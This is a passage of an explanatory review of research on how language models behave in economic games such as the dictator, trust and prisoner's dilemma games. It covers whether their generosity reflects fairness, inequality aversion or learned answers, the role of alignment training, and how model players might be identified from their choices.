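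Bin Tareaf's models were also small and mostly from earlier generations, but most of them gave more than people do in the later rounds of a ten-round public goods game, a difference that a single round would miss. People typically start by contributing about half of their money and end at about 15 percent. Eight of the eleven models with complete results also started near half, but by the last round ten of the eleven were contributing between 48 and 100 percent. Only Qwen3-32B had cut its contributions to nothing.

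De Melo and colleagues ran their prisoner's dilemma with both older and newer models. Claude 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each cooperated in 57 percent of rounds, while OpenAI's models went from 43 percent for GPT-4o to 54 percent for GPT-5.2. Newer models that reason were no less cooperative overall, which seems to contradict Li and Shirado. But cooperating can benefit a selfish player over 20 rounds with a partner who returns favours, unlike in a single round, so a selfish player that reasons well may cooperate too.

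The final round helps separate the two motives because there are no later rounds for the model's choice to affect. Defecting against a cooperative partner earned the model 7 points instead of 5 and cut the partner's payoff from 5 points to 2. Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round with the forgiving partner, giving up 2 points to spare the partner a loss of 3. GPT-5.2 always defected, which suggests that its earlier cooperation was strategic. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and only sometimes otherwise. The three models cooperated at similar rates overall, so an average over 20 rounds would have hidden these differences.

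De Melo and colleagues also found that some of the older models' choices came from poor understanding. When they changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did, the older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, while the newer ones always did. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations differ in training and size as well as in reasoning. They also asked the newer models to explain every choice but didn't ask the older models to do so in their main runs, and asking for explanations can change how a model plays.

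*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, November 2026) reports results for the newest models to play the classic games. It covers eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, in five of the games that Mei and colleagues had used. The models' answers clustered around the most common human choices. Several models seemed more typical of people than actual people did on Mei and colleagues' statistical test, because a player who always makes the most common choice can never look unusual.

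The results were different when Saxena and colleagues compared the spread of answers. They divided the possible answers into ten equal ranges and measured how far each model's distribution was from the human one. All eight models were further from the human distribution than a player who picked among the ranges at random would be.

These scores measure how far models differ from people, but not in which direction, and they average games of giving and trust with a game about risk, so they cannot show whether GPT-6 or Gemini 4 gives more than people do. The comparisons of dictator gifts and ultimatum offers stop at the 2025 generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The prisoner's dilemma results extend to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

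## Is it generosity, dislike of inequality or a learned answer?

A model that splits $100 evenly may be acting as if it wants the other player to have money, or as if it dislikes ending up with more than someone else. It may also have learned that people approve of giving half. A single even split fits all three explanations, but they predict different choices in other situations. A generous player may keep giving after the other player has caught up, while one who only dislikes inequality stops there. An answer learned for a famous game should change when the game no longer looks familiar.

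### Inferring an objective from choices

Economists can't observe what people want, so they infer it from what people choose. They write a formula, called a utility function, that scores every outcome and has at least one unknown weight. Then they find the weight for which the player's choices come closest to the highest available scores. The result describes a player who behaves as if maximizing the score, but it doesn't imply that a person, let alone a model, has done the calculation.

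Mei and colleagues gave each outcome the score

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

where b lies between 0 and 1. A player with b = 1 cares only about their own money, and one with b = 0 only about the partner's. At b = 0.5, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. For each value of b, they worked out the best score a player could expect with partners drawn from the classroom platform, and measured how far the actual choices fell short. Across the games, the average squared shortfall was smallest at b = 0.5 for both versions of ChatGPT and at b = 0.6 for people.

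The difference between chatbots and people is less clear than it appears from these two numbers. For people, the shortfall is 0.05 at b = 0.5 and 0.04 at b = 0.6. For ChatGPT-4, it rounds to 0.03 at both values.

Part of the fit at 0.5 is also automatic. When two players divide a fixed sum, b = 0.5 gives every division the same score. Keeping all $100 scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and an even split scores 25 + 25 = 50. Even the most selfish dictator therefore fits b = 0.5 perfectly. The best choice is to keep everything when b is above 0.5 and to give everything away when b is below 0.5, so no value of b explains why ChatGPT-4 always gave exactly half.

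Mei and colleagues therefore also tried a version with square roots:

(b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²

The square roots make an extra dollar count for less when a player already has a lot. At b = 0.5, keeping all $100 now scores 25 and an even split scores 50, the highest possible. At b = 0.6, the best gift is about $31. In the dictator game, this formula gives estimates of b of 0.50 for ChatGPT-4, 0.58 for ChatGPT-3 and 0.66 for people, whereas the simple weighted sum put all three between 0.50 and 0.52.

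In the ultimatum game, the model of a purely selfish player (b = 1) best fit both chatbots and people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT-4 is selfish, because an even split is close to the most profitable offer when people reject low ones.

### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function in which players care about the gap between the two payoffs:

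own payoff − A × (amount ahead of the partner) − B × (amount behind the partner)

A is the weight on being ahead, and B is the weight on being behind. Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time.

Suppose a player with A = 0.3 divides $100. Keeping everything puts the player $100 ahead and scores 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 70. An even split scores 50, so the player keeps everything. With A = 0.7, keeping everything scores only 30, so the player splits evenly. Each dollar given away costs the player $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so giving raises the score only if A is above 0.5, and only until the two players have equal amounts.

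Beyond that point, giving another dollar costs the player $1 and widens the gap in the partner's favour by $2. The score falls even if the player doesn't mind being behind, so a player with this utility function never gives away more than half. Llama 3.2 3B's average offer of 68 percent needs another explanation, such as the altruism that Araujo and Uhlig suggest or confusion about the rules. The formula also doesn't easily explain gifts between nothing and half, such as ChatGPT-3's usual $30. Researchers account for these by assuming choices are partly random.

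The trust game is a better test because giving both players equal payoffs can require an uneven split of the receiver's money. In the case Mei and colleagues analysed, the investor has sent $50 and kept $50, and the receiver holds $150. Returning $50 would leave both with $100. People returned only slightly more than that on average, but ChatGPT-4 returned $89, which left it with $61 and the investor with $139. ChatGPT-3 returned even more.

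Generosity or gratitude for the investment could explain why both chatbots left themselves with so much less than the investor, but a dislike of inequality can't. ChatGPT-4 also often used a simple rule, returning the $50 and half of the $100 profit. This leaves the investor with three times as much as the receiver, even though the rule sounds fair.

### Do models dislike inequality more than people do?

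*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, estimated both weights for models that anyone can download. In its dictator game, the other player could reject the offer, but the dictator would then keep the whole pot, so offering nothing was still the most profitable choice.

The model advised a dictator called Player A, took the role of Player A, or played as itself. The table gives the estimated weight on being ahead and the share offered from each of these three viewpoints when the model did not have to explain its choice.

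| Model | Weight on being ahead | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Playing as itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.0 | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.8 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.6 | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.5 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
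| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | no estimate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cook and colleagues cite human weights of about 0.42 and 0.49 from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. Cook and colleagues swap Fehr and Schmidt's symbols and don't say whether they also swapped the human figures, so it is unclear which figure is the weight on being ahead. Both are below the tipping point of 0.5, while eight of the nine estimates for models are far above it.

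The exact sizes of these weights are uncertain because every weight above 0.5 leads to the same even split. The estimates therefore depend on how much of the variation in a model's answers is treated as random. A strong dislike of inequality with a lot of randomness predicts the same answers as a weaker dislike with less randomness. The data support a weight above 0.5 for OLMo 2, but not the claim that it dislikes being ahead eight times as much as people do.

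The differences between viewpoints are stronger evidence against a fixed preference. Scout offered almost nothing as an adviser and nearly half as a player, perhaps because a good adviser sets aside its own taste for equality. That wouldn't explain why Mistral Small 3.1 gave 44 percent as Player A but only 16 percent as itself. In one first-person prompt that Cook and colleagues published, the recipient is the user, which gives a model trained to please its users a reason to be generous. Yet both Mistral Small models gave more as Player A, when the recipient was a fictional Player B.

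Results for Gemma also depend on the experiment. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Gemma model in the ultimatum game put a weight of 0.54 on being ahead and 0.45 on being behind, whereas people usually put more weight on being behind. A dictator with those weights would split evenly, but Gemma 3 gave nothing from any of the three viewpoints.

### The same choice as a currency trade

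Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as other problems with the same structure. In one version, a currency trader with a $100,000 position can offer a buyer a discount, which takes the place of the gift. The trader loses the amount of the discount if the buyer accepts and sells at the full market price if the buyer refuses, so the most profitable discount is zero.

Both Llama 4 models chose zero in the currency versions, although Scout had given 46 percent when it played the ordinary game as itself. Other models also moved towards zero, by different amounts, as the task looked less like sharing and the other party became more anonymous.

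This result fits a learned answer, since a model may not recognize the dictator game in a currency trade. The models also referred less to bargaining research in their written reasoning. But the disguise changed the moral situation as well as the appearance. A generous person who would share a windfall with a stranger has no obvious reason to offer a bank a discount, and people give less to anonymous or distant recipients. Cook and colleagues also found their disguises through a lot of trial and error. The currency version shows that the models' generosity depends on context, as people's does, but it can't show that the models were repeating a learned answer.

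Giving the models personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 invented personas with details such as age, job and home town, and collected about 25,000 answers from each. Persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6 percent for any other model. Gemma now gave something, though it was more likely to give little or nothing when its persona had a background in business, education or science. The other models mostly kept to fairly even splits and changed only their reasons. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, offered 45 percent as an accountant and cited its professional values.

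### Do models recognize the game?

The models' explanations are the strongest sign of recognition. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by citing game theory and noting that offers of 40 to 50 percent "are commonly accepted." That is true of the ultimatum game, which Phi 4 had apparently confused with the game it was playing. In this game, a rejection would have left it with everything. Gemma 3 made a similar mistake while offering almost nothing, and wrote that it was betting the other player would "accept something rather than nothing." Some of the models' apparent dislike of inequality may therefore be an attempt to avoid a rejection that could not have reduced their payoff.

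But recognizing the game doesn't by itself determine the answer. The research literature contains both the selfish solution and the finding that people share, and Gemma referred to the literature when it kept everything. Reciting a learned answer can explain the generosity only if something also makes most models give the approved one. Training models to please people is the obvious candidate, and the next section examines it.

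People approve most of an even split. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), ratings of how appropriate a gift is rose from −0.75 for giving nothing to 0.78 for giving 5 out of 10. They fell to 0.52 for giving 6, still well above the 0.18 for giving 4. A player who wants approval and is unsure of the right amount should therefore lean towards giving too much, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain.

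*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) asked eight models to divide various amounts of money, water or rice, using ten neutral wordings. Most answers centred on an even split. When models departed from it, they tended to give more than half, and Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B did so often. Gemini also gave away much more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", though the two are the same. Neither generosity nor a dislike of inequality explains that difference. The paper suggests that models may rely on fairness as a safe answer, but it also lists biases in training and the absence of self-interest as possible causes.

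### Games without a famous answer

Games in which the experimenter changes the value of a gift before it reaches the recipient can separate these explanations. *Uncovering the fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafai, 2025) used this method with ChatGPT. Suppose a dictator has $100 and the experimenter triples whatever the dictator gives. A dictator who halves the money gives $50, and the recipient ends up with $150. One who wants equal payoffs gives $25, which leaves both with $75. One who wants the largest total gives everything.

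*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) varied the payoffs more widely. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama and Mistral, chose between two outcomes that gave each player 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. There were 240 different pairs of outcomes, too many for each to have a well-known answer.

Most of the models cared about the two players' combined payoff as well as their own. Equality generally mattered less, though it had a clear effect on Llama 2 70B and Mixtral. A habit of splitting evenly would not produce this pattern, so these models had learned something broader than the answer to one game. The standard dictator game can't show a concern for the combined payoff, because every split has the same total.

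### Can we trust the reasons models give?

Leng and Yuan analysed what the models wrote before each choice, using a method they call SUVA, for state, understanding, value and action. The state is the prompt, and the action is the final choice. Another model labelled each sentence written before the choice as understanding if it restated the task, or as value if it appealed to a value such as fairness or self-interest. A statistical program then predicted the choice from the values mentioned and the payoffs available.

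In the 240 simple choices, the predictions were right 83 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model. Some of this accuracy came from the payoffs, so it overstates how much the reasons reveal. A separate analysis compared answers to the same question. Appeals to total welfare made a generous choice about 30 percentage points more likely in the GPT and Llama 3 models. Appeals to self-interest made it roughly 15 to 25 points less likely in the GPT models.

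Leng and Yuan interpret these effects as causal because answers to the same prompt differ only by chance. But a random early turn towards generosity could produce both the kind words and the kind choice. Removing the reasoning is a more direct test. Without the instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 and Mixtral became less prosocial, while Llama 3 70B became less self-interested. What a model writes before choosing can therefore affect its choice. This doesn't mean that its stated reason is the real one, since Phi 4 gave a coherent explanation that described the wrong game.

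### Changing the model from the inside

Two experiments alter a model's internal activity instead of relying on its stated reasons. Cook and colleagues compared the activity produced by pairs of nearly identical prompts, one calling the model "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "a fair and equitable agent." They then added or subtracted the difference while the model was answering. Steering towards self-interest moved offers in the ordinary dictator game towards zero, and steering towards fairness moved them towards half. When steered strongly enough towards fairness, even Gemma 3 gave about half.

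All the prompt pairs described the currency trade, yet the adjustment also worked in the dictator game. The models must therefore represent fairness and self-interest in a way common to both tasks. This counts against the idea that they store a separate answer for each famous game.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features, and selected the features that differed most between prompts telling the model to be generous and prompts telling it to be selfish. Some of these features are usually active in tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Switching those to their selfish settings lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, while switching the features linked to quick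 associations lowered it by 1 point.

Zhang and colleagues then applied a generous push, derived only from the dictator game, to other games. In the trust game, the generous push raised the average investment from 16 to 43 percent, and a selfish push lowered it to 3 percent. The generous push also raised contributions to the public good and offers in the ultimatum game. It hardly changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't simply making every number larger.

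These experiments show that researchers can make a model more or less generous across games, but they don't show that one general motive produces its ordinary behaviour. Without intervention, Llama 3.1 8B gave 46 percent as dictator, far more than people give on average, but invested only 16 percent in the trust game, far less than the half that people usually invest. Investing is risky and giving isn't, which may partly explain the difference. Still, a generally generous player should not invest so much less than people do when investing makes both players better off if the receiver is fair.

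### Does it matter that the money is imaginary?

A generous person normally gives something up, but a model loses nothing by giving away imaginary dollars, so it may give the approved answer simply because doing so requires no sacrifice. Leng and Yuan tried raising the stakes by telling three models that 100 points were worth anything from $0.01 to $10,000. They also described the models' annual income as $17,000, $74,202 or $216,056. The choices hardly changed, although GPT-4 and Mixtral were slightly more selfish at the lowest income. But this test can't show whether the models would be as generous if giving required a sacrifice, because they lose nothing whether the imaginary stake is a cent or $10,000.

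The missing payoff can't explain why the results differ, though. Gemma 3 gave nothing and OLMo 2 gave half of the same imaginary money. Scout gave nearly half in the dictator game and nothing in the currency trade, with no real money at stake in either. Imaginary money may make the approved answer easier to give, but something else determines when a model gives it. The missing payoff also changes what the estimated weights mean. When people play for real money, a weight measures what they will give up for someone else, but for a model it measures only how the model treats money that a prompt describes as its own.

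## Does alignment training cause it?

Alignment training is a popular and plausible explanation for the generosity of chat models, but few experiments test it. The most direct comparison so far, on seven families of small open models, found no consistent rise in cooperation after training. Other experiments show that training can make a model more or less selfish, but they don't show that ordinary alignment training made ChatGPT generous.

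### From ratings to money

The explanation is that people who compare a model's answers prefer the kind, fair and cooperative ones, so training makes such answers more likely. This tendency then carries over to situations the raters never judged, such as dividing an imaginary $100.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, assert the first step and give a formula for the second. In the standard form of RLHF, the ideal result of training is

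new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward is a score that predicts the raters' approval. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Suppose a base model gave like human players in the dictator game, offering half in 20 percent of its answers and nothing in 36 percent. If an even split scores 2β more than every other answer, training multiplies its odds by about 7.4. The model would then give half in 65 percent of its answers and nothing in 16 percent. With an advantage of 5β, it would give half 97 percent of the time. If raters consistently favor even splits, training could therefore turn a human-like range of gifts into something close to the behavior of ChatGPT-4, which always gave $50.

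The third step is the weakest, because ordinary ratings don't directly reward an even split in a dictator game. The example works only if training a model to give considerate replies also makes it divide money fairly.

Most researchers who blame alignment training infer its effect from the behaviour of finished models. Araujo and Uhlig suspected alignment training because two small models offered well over half. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, suggest that general goals such as helpfulness may explain why GPT-4o puts other people's safety before its own in questions about self-driving cars. Neither team compared a model with its own base version.

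A proper test would give the same games to the same model before and after alignment training. If the explanation is right, the base version should play roughly as people do and the aligned version more generously, with most of the change coming when training starts to use raters' preferences. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models such as GPT-4, because they have no access to the base versions. Even with open models, the base version follows instructions less reliably, so it may play differently simply because it misunderstood the game.

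### The same models before and after training

Base and aligned versions differ in how kindly they talk about people. When prompts asked six pairs of open models to express liking, dislike or indifference towards various social groups, about a third of the base versions' replies were negative, as the prompts called for, compared with only about 9 percent of the aligned versions' replies. When the same models simulated survey respondents describing the two main American political parties, the base versions were more negative than real respondents and most aligned versions were more positive. This fits the first two steps, but these results show only how the models talk about groups, not whether they would give them money.

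*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared how three versions of each of seven model families played: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or other rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see up to 40 past rounds, averaged over the seven families and all the payoffs tested.

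| What counts as cooperating | Base | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Taking less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Paying to benefit two other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteering for a task that benefits everyone | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joining a project that needs several members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

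Average cooperation fell in all five games, mostly during training on example answers, before the final stage. These averages are weak evidence against alignment training as the cause of excess prosociality, because the base models are a poor baseline. Three of them (SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1) contributed to the public good at least 98 percent of the time, whatever the payoffs. Mistral's base version contributed about 48 percent of the time at every payoff, which is close to chance.

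SmolLM2's near-perfect record of cooperation is especially doubtful. In another game, two players each claim a sum of money and do best together if both claim the maximum, but the same base model claimed close to the minimum. It may have been picking the first option listed rather than cooperating.

The whole fall in public goods contributions comes from the three families whose base versions contributed almost every time. In the other four families, the fully trained versions contributed more often than the base versions, by between 3 and 41 percentage points. But these increases aren't enough to support the explanation that alignment training causes excess prosociality. When players could pay to benefit two others, only one of those four families became more cooperative, by about 2 points, and another fell by 33.

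The training also differed between families. DeepSeekMath's final stage was reinforcement learning for mathematics, so the fall in its contributions to the public good, from 36 percent to 4 percent, is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding kindness.

Repeated play complicates the question because cooperation then depends on retaliation as well as generosity. When Liu and colleagues let models see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by only 1 point in base models, but by about 8 points in models trained on examples and 11 in models from the final training stage. They suggest that a model that answers defection with defection may provoke its copies to do the same, so that cooperation never recovers.

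A single round avoids this problem. In a single-round public goods game, the final stage of training raised contributions by an average of about 9 points over the version trained only on examples. In the other two-option games, including a trust game, the average change was less than 4 points in either direction, and results often conflicted across model families.

Liu and colleagues tested one family, built on Qwen3-8B, after each of six training stages. In single rounds, the base model cooperated 55 percent of the time, averaged over the five games in the table. Training on examples lowered this to 40 percent. Training on human preferences then raised it to 56 percent, as predicted, but this was only about the base model's level. The next stage, which rewarded the model for following explicit instructions about its answers, raised cooperation to 67 percent, although it wasn't aimed at kindness.

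The results from these games are evidence against a general rule that alignment training makes models cooperate more. They don't show whether it teaches models to give half, because none of the games is a dictator or ultimatum game, the two in which models' even splits attracted the most attention.

### Do aligned models expect people to be kind?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether base or aligned models better predict what people do. They used 120 pairs of base and aligned models and more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. They measured the probability that each model assigned to each option a person could have chosen.

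The base version predicted people's behavior better than the aligned version in 213 of 235 comparisons. The advantage remained when both versions received identical prompts, so differences in prompt wording can't explain it. But aligned models predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment teaches a model how people ought to behave, which helps it predict behavior only where people act that way.

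The word "ought" is ambiguous, because raters may approve of fairness, while in game theory a player ought to do whatever serves their own interests. In the single-round games, the aligned version's predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution in 59 of 76 pairs. If the model had learned to expect kindness, its predictions should have moved away from that solution, at least in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where kindness and self-interest conflict.

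Still, how a model plays can differ from how it predicts others will play. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o cooperated in 97 percent of its first moves in a prisoner's dilemma but predicted that other players would do so only 53 percent of the time. Training could make a model more generous without making it predict more generosity from people.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, based on records of 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Base models predicted people's responses better than their further-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average gap was small but grew in newer models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It was largest in tasks about language and reasoning, so excess kindness is unlikely to be the main cause of the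 gap.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on people's choices in earlier experiments. This training made it better at predicting what people do in new tasks. Whether further training makes a model less human-like therefore depends on what the training rewards.

### Training a model to be selfish or moral

Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's preferences directly. They created one version meant to care only about its own payoff and another meant to be moral in a sense associated with Kant. The moral version was meant to weigh its expected payoff equally with the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it did.

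Each version learned from only 400 artificial examples, all prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Every example had different payoffs and included a worked calculation of the best choice. The researchers then tested both versions in that game and in trust and ultimatum games, which were not in the training examples. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

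| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained to be moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other player cooperates | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offers an even split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
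| Accepts an uneven split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The selfish version stopped repaying cooperation and returned money in the trust game much less often than before. But it still sometimes acted against its own interest. It cooperated on every first move, even though defecting would have earned it more given what it expected the other player to do. It also rejected every ultimatum offer of 15 points, although rejection left it with only 10. Lu and colleagues think it may have learned to cooperate first from their training data, which contained many cases where that was the best choice.

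They also estimated how strongly each version disliked being ahead, using a formula similar to Fehr and Schmidt's. The weight was 0.61 for the original GPT-4o, 0.44 for the moral version, 0.22 for the selfish version, and 0.24 for people. By this measure, 400 examples removed GPT-4o's excess, though the table shows that its choices still didn't resemble people's.

Instructions alone had much less effect. When the researchers only told GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested, it kept cooperating at high rates. Training also changed behavior in *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), which reports that training a model on economics problems moved its choices towards game-theoretic solutions in games it had never seen.

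Both experiments make the third step of the explanation more believable by showing that what a model learns in one setting can affect its choices in another. But the models were trained on economic problems with calculated answers, which are much closer to the test games than ratings of ordinary conversation are. The experiments show that training can change a model's generosity, but they don't establish where GPT-4o's generosity came from.

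### Inside an aligned model

Zhang and colleagues, who made Llama 3.1 8B more or less generous by changing its internal activity, found that it was already close to generous by default. As dictator, it gave 46 percent by default, 49 percent when prompted to be generous, and 22 percent when prompted to be selfish. We would expect this result whether alignment training made generosity the default or the model learned the even split from its pretraining data.

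Among the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, about two thirds of those related to strategy made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, and one third favoured words such as "split" and "equal". The aligned model therefore still had many features associated with selfish choices. Alignment training may have changed how readily the model uses them, but Zhang and colleagues studied only the aligned version. Repeating the measurements in the base version would show whether the balance had shifted. Cook and colleagues' steering experiments have the same limitation, because changing a finished model can't show which stage of training shaped it.

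### Other explanations

A model may learn to be fair before alignment training begins. Human writing often praises sharing and includes many accounts of people splitting money evenly in these games. The base version of Qwen3-8B cooperated about as often in single rounds as the version trained on human preferences, which suggests that such training isn't needed to produce cooperation.

The two explanations can also work together. In the formula for RLHF, training multiplies the probability the base model gives each answer, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. The base model could learn the even split from human text, and raters' approval could then make it the usual answer.

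Some apparent kindness comes from misunderstanding the instructions. The 2025 version of *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* compares how GPT-4o plays with instructions written for human participants and with a prompt rewritten for the model. In five versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated after the other player had defected 86 to 100 percent of the time with the original instructions, but no more than 8 percent of the time with the rewritten prompt. A researcher who used only the original instructions might have concluded that GPT-4o forgives almost unconditionally. Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the cooperation, however, because GPT-4o cooperated on more than 90 percent of its first moves under both prompts.

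Aligned models that give little, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3, are the hardest cases for the explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never cooperated in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, which might suggest that later training in reasoning removed some models' generosity. But Gemma 3 is not a reasoning model, and when developers trained the Qwen3-8B family further on mathematics and programming, its cooperation in single rounds stayed between 61 and 66 percent, above the base model's 55 percent.

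## Can a model be identified from its choices?

A model can be identified from its choices, but usually only by someone who already knows how that model plays. With that knowledge, a tester who saw one dictator-game gift from ChatGPT-4 and one from a random person could have told them apart about nine times out of ten. To a tester without it, ChatGPT-4 would have seemed slightly more typical of people than real people did. Identifying models in real studies is harder because models are rare among participants, different models choose differently, and many people are generous too.

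### Typical of people, or typical of the model?

Mei and colleagues used a test that requires no knowledge of the model. They drew one choice at random from the chatbot's answers and one from the human data, and checked which was more common among people. They did this 10,000 times per game. If both choices came from randomly chosen people, each would be the more common one equally often. The table shows ChatGPT-4's results.

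| Game and role | ChatGPT-4's choice more typical | Equally typical | Person's choice more typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 46% | 21% | 34% |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game, responder | 39% | 19% | 43% |
| Trust game, investor | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| Trust game, receiver | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Public goods game | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Risk game | 66% | 19% | 16% |
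| Prisoner's dilemma | 4% | 46% | 50% |

Averaged over the eight rows, ChatGPT-4 won 45 percent of the comparisons and lost 31 percent, so it passed. ChatGPT-3 won 30 percent and lost 45 percent, so it failed.

ChatGPT-4's two clear failures had different causes. In the prisoner's dilemma, 55 percent of people defected in the first round, so a player who cooperated could tie but never win. As the investor, ChatGPT-4 usually sent about half its money, while people tended towards one extreme or the other. The test penalizes rare choices rather than generous ones, so a person with unusual tastes would do worse than a chatbot that always made the most common choice.

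In a footnote, Mei and colleagues describe an alternative test that compares how often people and the chatbot make each choice. They considered it less in the spirit of Alan Turing's proposal because the tester would have to know the machine's habits in advance. They also note that the two tests can give opposite results. A chatbot that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every comparison in their test, but the alternative would identify it because its choices lack the variation found among people.

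ChatGPT-4 did this as proposer, always offering $50, so Mei and colleagues' test never counted against it. The ties in the table imply that about 34 percent of people also offered $50. A tester who knew that ChatGPT-4 always did so could attribute any other offer to the person. This would identify the person in 66 percent of comparisons, and guessing would be right in half of the rest, so the tester would be right about 83 percent of the time. In the dictator game, only about 21 percent of people gave exactly half, so the same method would be right about 90 percent of the time.

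The tester's knowledge has to be very specific, though. Someone who expected every model to give half would mistake DeepSeek-R1 for a person, because it gave almost nothing as dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment. Several other models there offered shares that rose and fell as the sum grew, so the share a model offers at one sum may be a poor guide to what it offers at another. Researchers can run their own instructions through the models they think participants are using, but they can't know what a participant has told the model to do.

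### What one generous choice tells us

In those comparisons, the tester knew that one of the two players was a model. A researcher usually has a large group with few models or none, so a generous choice is less likely to have come from a model.

In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT-4 cooperated 91.7 percent of the time and people 45.1 percent. A cooperative move is therefore about twice as likely from ChatGPT-4 as from a person, a likelihood ratio of about 2. This ratio alone doesn't give the probability that a cooperative player is ChatGPT-4, which also depends on how many of the players are models.

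Suppose that 50 of 1,000 players are copies of ChatGPT-4 and the other 950 are people. About 46 of the models and 428 of the people cooperate. Seeing a player cooperate therefore raises the probability that it is a model from 5 percent to about 10 percent (46 of 474). A researcher who excluded every cooperator would remove about nine people for each model.

The general rule is

odds after the choice = odds before the choice × likelihood ratio

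A probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. Doubling them gives 2 to 19, or about 10 percent.

Defection is stronger evidence that a player is human than cooperation is that the player is ChatGPT-4. People defected 54.9 percent of the time and ChatGPT-4 only 8.3 percent, so a single defection lowers the probability that the player is ChatGPT-4 from 5 percent to less than 1 percent.

An even split in the dictator game is stronger evidence that a player is a model than cooperation is. ChatGPT-4 always gave half and about 21 percent of people did, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.21, or about 4.8. With the same 50 models among 1,000 players, an even split raises the probability that a player is a model from 5 percent to 20 percent.

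### Why more games help less than expected

The obvious remedy is to have everyone play several games. Suppose a player gives half as dictator, offers half as proposer and cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. The likelihood ratios for these choices are about 4.8, 2.9 and 2.0. Their product, about 28, would raise the probability that the player is a model from 5 percent to about 60 percent.

But the multiplication is valid only if a person's choices in the different games are independent. People who give half as dictator are probably more likely than average to offer half and to cooperate. Once a player has given half, the two later choices are therefore weaker evidence that the player is a model.

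An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that among people who give half as dictator, 75 percent also offer half as proposer, and that 80 percent of those who do both cooperate. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.75, or about 1.3, for the offer and 0.917/0.8, or about 1.1, for cooperation. Together, the three choices multiply the odds by about 7 rather than 28, which gives a probability of 28 percent instead of 60. Mei and colleagues' results can't supply the real figures, because their human distributions mostly contain one choice per person.

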